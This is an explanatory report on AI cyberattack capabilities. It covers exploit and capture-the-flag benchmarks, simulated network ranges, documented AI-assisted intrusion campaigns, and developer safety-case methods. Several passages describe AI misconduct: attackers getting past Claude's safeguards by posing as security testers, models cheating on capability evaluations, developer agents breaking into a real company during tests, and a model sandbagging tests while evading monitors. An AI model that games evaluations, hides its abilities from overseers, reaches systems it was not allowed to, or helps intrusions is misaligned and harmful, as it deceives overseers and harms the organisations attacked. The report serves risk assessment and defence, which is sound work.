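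Known offenders are also a poor sample of everyone who tries. Researchers identified the firewall attacker and the man with the CV because both were careless, and Anthropic could see its two criminals because they used its service. Attackers who hide well, or who run open-weight models on their own computers, are much less likely to appear in a report. Amateurs who asked a model for help and failed are missing too, so we cannot calculate a success rate from these cases. The cases show that AI has helped some people with little skill break into real organisations, which RAND's first trial could not establish, but they don't show how many others could do the same.

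## How much of an attack can AI carry out alone in tests?

Cyber autonomy is easier to test than cyber enablement because researchers don't need to recruit people. They give a model a target and some tools, leave it to work, and check whether it succeeded. The simplest tests are puzzles that require a single skill, while the most realistic are simulated company networks that the model has to take over step by step.

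Researchers often switch off a model's safeguards before testing it, because a model may be able to do a task it refuses. On the RemoteExploitBench benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused every task. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security work, completed 95% of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

### Capture-the-flag tasks

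In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to retrieve a string hidden in a small, deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on these tasks in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

AISI has a suite of about 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

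GPT-5.5 soon scored higher than Mythos Preview on the expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite, with 71.4% compared with 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models didn't show this difference because the models' scores were too close to the maximum.

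Each capture-the-flag task tests one skill, and the format reveals from the start that there is a weakness to find. Nobody defends the system, and the exercise ends once the model has the flag. A model can also reach the flag by a shortcut that the evaluators didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A raw score may therefore overstate a model's skill unless somebody checks how the model got the flag.

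### How long a task can a model finish?

AISI also uses these tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, in this case 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then ran each model on the tasks and worked out how its success rate fell as they got longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

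AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, applies this method to the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

horizon after *t* months = starting horizon × 2^(*t* / doubling time)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, which would make them 2.8 times longer after a year. In February 2026, it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, horizons would become almost six times longer in a year.

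Both estimates are based on few models, the earlier one on even fewer. But the later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software engineering, a related but broader skill.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell by how much. To measure a horizon precisely, it needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and it had hardly any that were long enough for these two. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on computing. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

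The results also depend on how much computing a model may use. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to compare old models with new ones. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

Neither figure is very reliable. The 14-hour estimate is longer than the longest task, and the 2-hour estimate is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more. The estimates probably depend on how AISI fits the curve as well as on the token limit. The direction of the token limit's effect is clearer. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

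*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that even with the higher limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so further gains on hard tasks become increasingly expensive.

### Exploiting flaws in real software

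The next group of tests uses flaws found in real software. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 of them from 188 projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the patch, and succeeds if it writes an input that triggers the flaw. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 85.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. But triggering a flaw may only crash the program, and taking control of the computer it runs on is much harder.

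*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could turn software flaws into working exploits. University researchers designed the benchmark, and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the design and helped run some of the experiments. It has 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

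For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description, an input that triggers the flaw, and a running copy of the software to attack. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs code without permission. To prove success, it must retrieve a flag that it can't reach legitimately. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw.

The table shows results from May 2026 for five of the seven models. The researchers first ran the tasks with standard defences switched off, then repeated the successful ones with the defences on. These defences make it harder to turn a flaw into control of a machine. The last column gives the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, a measure Irregular proposed for judging whether an attack is economically feasible.

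| Model | Exploited the intended flaw (of 898) | Still succeeded with defences on | Got the flag through any flaw | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 | $35 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 | $25 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 | $22 | $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 18 | $9 | $675 |

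Among the models with a reported price, GPT-5.5 cost the most per attempt but the least per success, because it succeeded much more often. The defences stopped most of the exploits, including more than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's and more than four-fifths of GPT-5.5's.

In other respects, the main scores are too low. The two best models often reached the flag through a flaw they had found themselves rather than the intended one, which would serve a real attacker just as well. Some of the intended flaws may be impossible to exploit, and each model had only one attempt. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

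OpenAI has since reported much higher scores on ExploitGym. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures reproduced by the security company Penligent. In November, it reported 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

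These scores aren't comparable with those in the table. Wang and colleagues' result for GPT-5.5 is 13.4%, but Neowin lists 25.95% for the same model among OpenAI's results from mid-2026. A different set-up seems to have almost doubled the score. The rise within OpenAI's figures, from about 26% to nearly 50% in a few months, is better evidence of progress, provided OpenAI kept its set-up the same.

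Models' success at exploiting kernel flaws has risen similarly. Wang and colleagues treat this success as an especially strong sign of skill. In May, the best model exploited 22 of 193 kernel flaws. By November, GPT-6 Cyber had written working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 it had reproduced, ETV Bharat reports. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system.

A model may also have seen a published flaw in its training data, along with advice on exploiting it. This is a concern with ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 V8 flaws, on which Astra scored 100%. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 severe V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. According to Penligent, Astra scored 39% on the new set, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, down from 78.5% on the original.

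The 61-point drop is a good reason not to treat Astra's perfect score as mastery of V8, although the newer flaws may be harder, or OpenAI may have scored them more strictly, and 20 tasks is a small sample. Astra still scored more than three times as high as the older model on flaws that neither was likely to have memorised.

Irregular's FrontierCyber is the most realistic test in this group. It gives the model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal, such as changing text messages on a phone without permission. Nobody has planted a weakness or told the model where to find one. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra achieved the goal in 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found and exploited several zero-days, including one that let it run commands on servers using a popular database system.

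Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Irregular sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but its predictions were imperfect, since Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". But OpenAI says Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath, and that it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Experts led OpenAI's tests and may have steered the model towards promising parts of the software. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened".

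### Attacking a whole network

On a cyber range, the model has to work through many stages of an attack on its own. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI records how many steps the model completes and whether it finishes all 32.

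Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was the second. AISI later tested several models with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the July results below.

| Results published (2026) | Model | Attempts that finished | Average steps (of 32) |
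|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not given |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| July | Most capable US models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | None | 11 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

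A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its training, so the same model doubled its score between April and May without a new release. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of such a change, though. A result of 3 in 10 is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The average number of steps is firmer evidence of progress because it also counts steps completed in unfinished attempts.

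Kimi K3's single success may matter more than the table suggests, because its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, announced it as an open-weight model, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two earlier open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

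AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and failed to complete the range, so the result provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, the newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios that require a model to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

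GPT-6 Cyber was also tested on a mock power plant built by Dragos, an industrial security company. Dragos gave the model almost no information, but the model distinguished the industrial equipment from the ordinary computers, then found two zero-days in engineering software for the relays that protect the plant. The flaws exposed the relays' settings and the logic that trips the circuit breakers. That information would be valuable to an attacker who wanted to cut off the power, but the reported result did not include an outage.

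### From a range to a real network

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access to the network. That is very close to Google's original level for cyber autonomy, which concerned organisations with "a limited security posture". The main difference is that the test ranges begin after the break-in, which may matter little for poorly defended organisations. The attacker in Amazon's firewall case got into hundreds of networks by trying common passwords.

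Designers also make sure that a range has a way through it, which a real network may not have. AISI had a model look for weaknesses in a real system, AISI's own research platform. Using less than £150 of tokens, the model found a five-step chain that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. AISI says a routine review would probably have missed it. This was a single case, and the platform's engineers were available to help interpret the results.

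In a more worrying case, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were, according to OpenAI, being tested on ExploitGym at the time. They attacked a real company's systems, which nobody had designed for a model to solve.

The most important omission from AISI's ranges is defenders. The ranges have no security staff or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% of the time at evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

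On a network that people are watching, a model would need evasion more than any other skill. Results from undefended ranges may apply fairly well to a dental practice, which probably has nobody watching its network, but they are a much poorer guide to an attack on an electricity company. AISI has said it is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders.

Limits on computing can make the same tests understate what models can do. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond its own limit of 100 million tokens.

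A determined attacker could easily afford more tokens. AISI puts the price of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished the range, and more capable models may cost more. But newer models need fewer tokens for the same work. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third of the output tokens.

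These prices are low compared with an expert's time. At the salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed, a specialist costs about $250 an hour, so 20 hours of work would cost about $5,000. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and each attempt costs $150, each success costs $500, a tenth as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of servers, the initial break-in and the time someone spends checking on the model.

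An attacker who can try again will also succeed more often than 3 times in 10. On The Last Ones, three attempts would give a 66% chance of at least one success, and ten would give 97%. A different network might contain a step that the model can never complete, and trying again would not help there.

Each failure may also alert the victim. Suppose there is a 50% chance after every failed attempt that the victim notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever getting in is then 46%, even if he never gives up. If the victim always notices, the chance falls to 30%.

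When an attempt fails, the gang that extorts dental practices can move on to another victim. In the earlier example, it paid $500 per attempt and succeeded 2% of the time, so each success cost $25,000. If a model made each attempt for $150, each success would cost the gang less than that at any success rate above 0.6%.

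## Have attackers used AI to automate real attacks?

By September 2025, attackers were using AI to carry out most of the steps of an intrusion, seven months before any model finished AISI's simulated company network. Google also dropped its separate level for cyber autonomy that September. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which noticed a group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

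### The GTG-1002 campaign

The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators had built a program that split each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to work for a security company and to be testing defences.

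A typical attack had six phases:

1. A person chose the target.
2. Claude studied the target's systems, often working on several targets at once.
3. Claude looked for a vulnerability and wrote and tested an exploit. A person reviewed the findings and decided whether to break in.
4. Claude collected passwords and other credentials, worked out what each one opened and moved to further systems. A person approved access to the most sensitive ones.
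5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. A person decided what to steal.
6. Claude wrote up the attack so that other operators could take over.

Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. It also estimated, from the speed, number and pattern of the requests, that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. In both examples, the operator accounted for less than 15% of the working time.

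The estimate leaves out the work of building the attack framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and said that people had done it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. If a single operator ran it, AI cut the labour by roughly the factor of ten that Google required in version 2.0, not counting the work of building the attack framework. The group could spread that work over every later target by reusing the framework.

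Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and gave no exact number. If it meant four, about one in eight targets was breached. But the victims included major technology companies and government agencies, which are probably much harder to attack than most small businesses.

Claude also reported false successes, including credentials that didn't work and an important discovery that was actually public information. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of that checking would be easy to automate, such as testing whether a password works, but judging whether a document is really secret is harder.

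### What the critics said

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which reports on an intrusion usually include. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes these indicators as hard evidence that other defenders can use to look for the same attack. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs. That may have helped those organisations, but everyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened.

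Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. This would be a good objection to a claim that AI had invented new attacks, but it matters less for cyber autonomy, which doesn't require new ones.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done anyway. Network scanners and password crackers ran without much human help long before Claude existed. Some of the 80 to 90% may therefore be work that attackers had already automated, and the uplift from AI is unknown because that share is unknown.

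Others questioned Anthropic's motives. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports a suspicion that the company was exaggerating AI's abilities as a marketing tactic. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, and its report recommends using AI for defence. But the company also made admissions that reflect badly on its product, including that the attackers had fooled its safeguards and that its model had made things up.

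Anthropic's figures still deserve some caution. It first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". Jackson and colleagues accepted the 80 to 90% estimate and called the case a "critical turning point". The case is good evidence that a skilled group could delegate most of the steps, but much weaker evidence for the exact share delegated.

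Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could have built something of their own. She suggested they wanted to be seen. If so, attackers who prefer to stay hidden may work differently.

### Automated attacks in 2026

More cases followed, and the evidence no longer comes from only one company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Google and the FBI published their own findings in November. The table shows which stages the attackers automated.

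| Attackers | What AI did | What people did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group (GTG-20006) | Set up phishing, rebuilt malware that security products had detected, renewed stolen access, extracted and organised data | Chose each target and refined the workflows | Anthropic's records of its use of Claude |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group (GTG-50014) | Searched for leaked credentials, explored victims' systems, copied data | Set the goals and extorted victims | Same |
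| Chinese-speaking espionage group (GTG-10007) | Searched for zero-days, wrote and tested exploits, gathered public intelligence on a schedule | Took part directly in the intrusions | Same |
| Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) | Tested websites for vulnerabilities and exploited them | Chose targets and sought payment | Same |
| French-speaking political hacker (GTG-50029) | Studied targets, reviewed code, checked findings | Chose targets and published stolen data | Same |
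| Operator of "exploit_agent" | Found vulnerabilities by studying software updates, wrote exploits and launched them | Built the system; role in later stages unclear | An exposed server that Google found |
| Various users of ARTEX, an open-source tool | Several stages of an intrusion | Not specified | FBI alert with technical indicators |

The ShinyHunters cases come closest to the automated crime that Google described in 2024. These attackers took whatever they could find and often didn't understand the networks they were in. In one case, they broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These tokens can let someone into an account without a password. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work.

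The criminal known as GTG-50020 found one way to attack an AI company and used it, with small changes, against about thirty of them in four days. AI adapted the attack to each company's systems, whereas a script would have worked only if the systems were identical. Adapting an attack used to take a person's time for every victim, so automating this work lets each attacker make more attempts.

The Russian group used AI agents to automate malware evasion, a process defenders used to be able to slow down. When a security product began detecting the group's malware, the agents changed the program and retested it until the product missed it. Evasion was a weak point for Astra in Irregular's tests, but an attacker who can practise against a copy of the defence can keep trying after many failures. Trial and error doesn't work against security staff who are watching a live network.

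Anthropic notes that in July 2026 Microsoft Threat Intelligence described the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests, under the name CaptiveCrunch. But the account of how much AI did in the attacks comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also says that its cases are the most notable it found rather than typical ones, and it can see only what people do with Claude.

Google found a system called exploit_agent on a server that an attacker had left exposed, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The system used several AI models to turn newly released patches into attacks on popular web software. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities with no human in the loop. The server also held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French websites.

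An attacker's own server is good evidence because he didn't prepare it for an audience. But the files include a comment describing the system as a "pilot", and it's unclear how many of the stolen files came from automated attacks. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that Google distinguished these cases from attacks that are autonomous at every stage.

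The FBI's alert about ARTEX includes indicators that other organisations can check, which addresses one complaint about the GTG-1002 report. According to an FBI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), attackers had used the tool since at least August against sectors including finance, government and technology. Attackers have also used similar tools for narrower jobs, such as scanning many organisations in Asia for weaknesses with a modified version of PentAGI between late August and early October, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*. Scanning is only the start of an attack, so these organisations may have lost nothing.

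All these tools "trade stealth for velocity", in Google's words. They leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code, which helps defenders who watch for them.

In an earlier case, from May 2026, criminals used AI for one difficult stage of an attack, developing a working exploit for a zero-day in a popular administration tool. The exploit bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company's discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. The criminals still had to use the exploit competently, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that their own mistakes probably also got in the way.

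Some attackers avoid paying for the AI. The political hacker ran his campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Google's security firm Mandiant found victims who were charged more than $100,000 in a day for use of their stolen accounts. Attackers who steal keys themselves pay almost nothing for computing. Underground sellers ask between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, so 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for one attempt on its simulated network, would cost $10 to $2,500.

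### The work that people kept

In the cases Anthropic studied, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. These jobs could become the new bottleneck. Suppose the gang's model breaks into 300 dental practices a night, but bargaining with each victim takes a gang member two hours. Five members working eight hours a day can deal with 20 victims. The gang earns nothing from the other 280, although those victims' files are still locked. The gang could hand the bargaining to a model too, if it trusted the model with the money.

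More automation doesn't necessarily mean more damage per attack. Anthropic says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in its 2026 report. Automation mainly made attacks cheaper, which Anthropic believes makes more victims worth attacking. This is what one would expect from the economics of cybercrime, but neither Anthropic nor Google has shown that the average victim is now smaller.

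The NCSC judged in May 2025 that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, and that skilled people would still need to be involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of independent experts published in February 2026, found that AI was automating more parts of cyberattacks but that nobody had reported a fully autonomous one. The later cases are consistent with both judgements, although exploit_agent comes close to full autonomy in simple attacks on websites. The NCSC was writing about advanced attacks, whereas Google's original autonomy level required only opportunistic ones.

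### Have the totals moved?

Google found that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed and the number of exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026, so the share of vulnerabilities with an exploit hardly changed. More exploits would be expected if automation had made attacks much easier, but the increase may also have happened because attackers had more known vulnerabilities to exploit, partly because defenders were using AI to find flaws.

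The figures for zero-days are less steady. Google counted an average of 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the first seven months averaged 9.4, so most of the increase came from August. A few busy groups, or one widely used product with several flaws, could produce a month like that.

The time from a flaw's disclosure to an attack is a better test of automation, because AI should shorten it directly. In 2026, attackers targeted hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, became public. The security company GreyNoise thought the attackers had probably used AI. But the NCSC had already said in 2025 that the gap had shrunk to days, and one fast campaign is weak evidence about the average.

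AI also makes some of these numbers less reliable. PHP, a programming language that many websites use, received patches for two flaws in October. Hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work then appeared online. Anyone who counted published exploits without testing them would have wrongly concluded that the danger had risen sharply.

Counting ransomware incidents and victims would come closer to measuring actual harm, but it is difficult. Many tallies rely on the names that gangs publish to pressure victims, so they omit those who pay quickly and may include companies the gangs never attacked. Anthropic has counted 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but better detection would raise that number even if crime stayed the same.

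A clear rise in attacks would not by itself show that AI had caused it. Gangs also grow when ransoms go up, when police pressure eases or when a popular product turns out to be insecure, and a new law may require victims to report more attacks. Suppose attacks rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year and investigators find signs of AI agents in 200 of the 1,500. If they missed none, agents could explain at most 200 of the 500 extra attacks, and fewer if some of those attackers would otherwise have done the work by hand.

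A flat total wouldn't show that AI had made no difference either, since better defences could have cancelled out its effect. Researchers could learn more by comparing organisations exposed to the attacks AI automates best with similar organisations that aren't. They would also need to know which attackers used AI, which is harder to tell when attackers use stolen keys, because the activity appears to come from the keys' rightful owner.

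### Break-ins with no malicious user

In 2026, several developers' own AI agents entered outside organisations' systems during tests, although no user intended harm. The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over it in November. OpenAI rejects the allegations. Google's cyber categories don't cover such incidents because the categories concern misuse, which requires a person who intends harm. Safeguards such as screening users and refusing criminal requests don't help when the user is the developer and the request is a legitimate test. These incidents involve the same hacking skills as misuse, but preventing them requires the developer to control what its agents can reach and do.

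## How do developers decide that a model has crossed a cyber threshold?

Developers rely mainly on tests and expert judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, because evidence from real attacks usually comes too late, after the model is in use. They make the decision themselves, since the rules in Europe and California largely leave developers to define and apply their own thresholds.

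Companies differ in the details, but the decision usually has six steps:

1. The developer writes a threat model of the attacks it wants to prevent.
2. It chooses proxy tasks, which it can test safely and which should reflect the ability it is worried about.
3. It works on elicitation, trying to get the model's best performance on those tasks.
4. It compares the results with an alert threshold, a score that warns that the real threshold may be near.
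5. Experts examine what the automatic tests can't settle.
6. An internal body weighs the evidence and rules on the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of these steps for a single model. OpenAI considered three kinds of catastrophe: an exploit that could spread by itself through widely used software, an attack on industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that cost billions of dollars. For each, it asked whether Astra reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needed. It tested the model on four public benchmarks and two of its own, and its experts supervised attacks on real software in a laboratory. Irregular ran separate tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

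The card gives no alert threshold for the cyber tests. OpenAI does publish alert thresholds for biology, including 31% on a set of virology questions, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The card shows that Astra did much better than its predecessor at hacking, but not what score would have been enough for a Critical rating.

### How to argue that a model can't do something

Developers have mostly defended their models by arguing that the models lack a dangerous ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at GovAI and AISI (2024), sets out this argument in full for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries already use them.

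The template starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down until each part is specific enough to test. One line of the argument goes like this:

- The model does not make conventional cyberattacks unacceptably more dangerous.
- In particular, it can't help a technical person without security expertise to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
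- In tests, it stays below the apprentice's score on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
- The tasks, the passing score and the test conditions are good enough substitutes for a real attack.

The final claim is the hardest to support. To set the score properly, evaluators need to know how well real non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only a search engine. Goemans and colleagues admit that experiments to measure this are imperfect, because volunteers may be less determined than criminals.

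Developers are advised to begin with the "easiest" threat models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't help with a simple attack, it probably can't help with a harder one. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. That assumption doesn't always hold, since Astra solved a larger share of Irregular's "Hard" challenges than of its "Medium" ones.

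Nobody can write tests for kinds of attack that don't exist yet. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm could happen before anyone notices, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the model is open-weight, the company can't effectively withdraw it.

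### Where the argument fails

Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Goemans and colleagues recommend improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort makes little difference, but some attackers may still get better results from the model. For example, a state might train a model on a private collection of vulnerabilities.

Refusals cause a similar problem, because the way evaluators count them can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63% on one of the company's biology tests, which has an alert threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%.

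Time limits also affect scores. Wang and colleagues gave models two hours for each ExploitGym task, whereas OpenAI limited Astra's tokens but not its time. OpenAI also used a newer version of the benchmark, with 869 tasks. These differences may explain part of the gap between OpenAI's scores and the original ones. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Even with perfect elicitation, the tests may leave out the ability that matters. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks their model does badly on, and suggest that outsiders review the selection. Their own template has a similar gap, since it mainly covers increases in an attacker's skill and they leave larger or more frequent attacks to future research. A developer could use it to show that a model doesn't help amateurs attack a power network, but miss that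 the model lets a gang extort hundreds of dental practices a night. The template fits cyber enablement much better than cyber autonomy.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models were very unlikely to be capable of this. OpenAI has since found that, when pushed to evade its monitors, Astra can underperform in tests without them noticing. This doesn't show that Astra is inclined to do so. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

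Sandbagging can lower a model's score but not raise it, so it is a reason to doubt only rulings that a model is safe. Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions should bring out abilities it is hiding, but Goemans and colleagues note that this can fail if the examples don't suit the model well.

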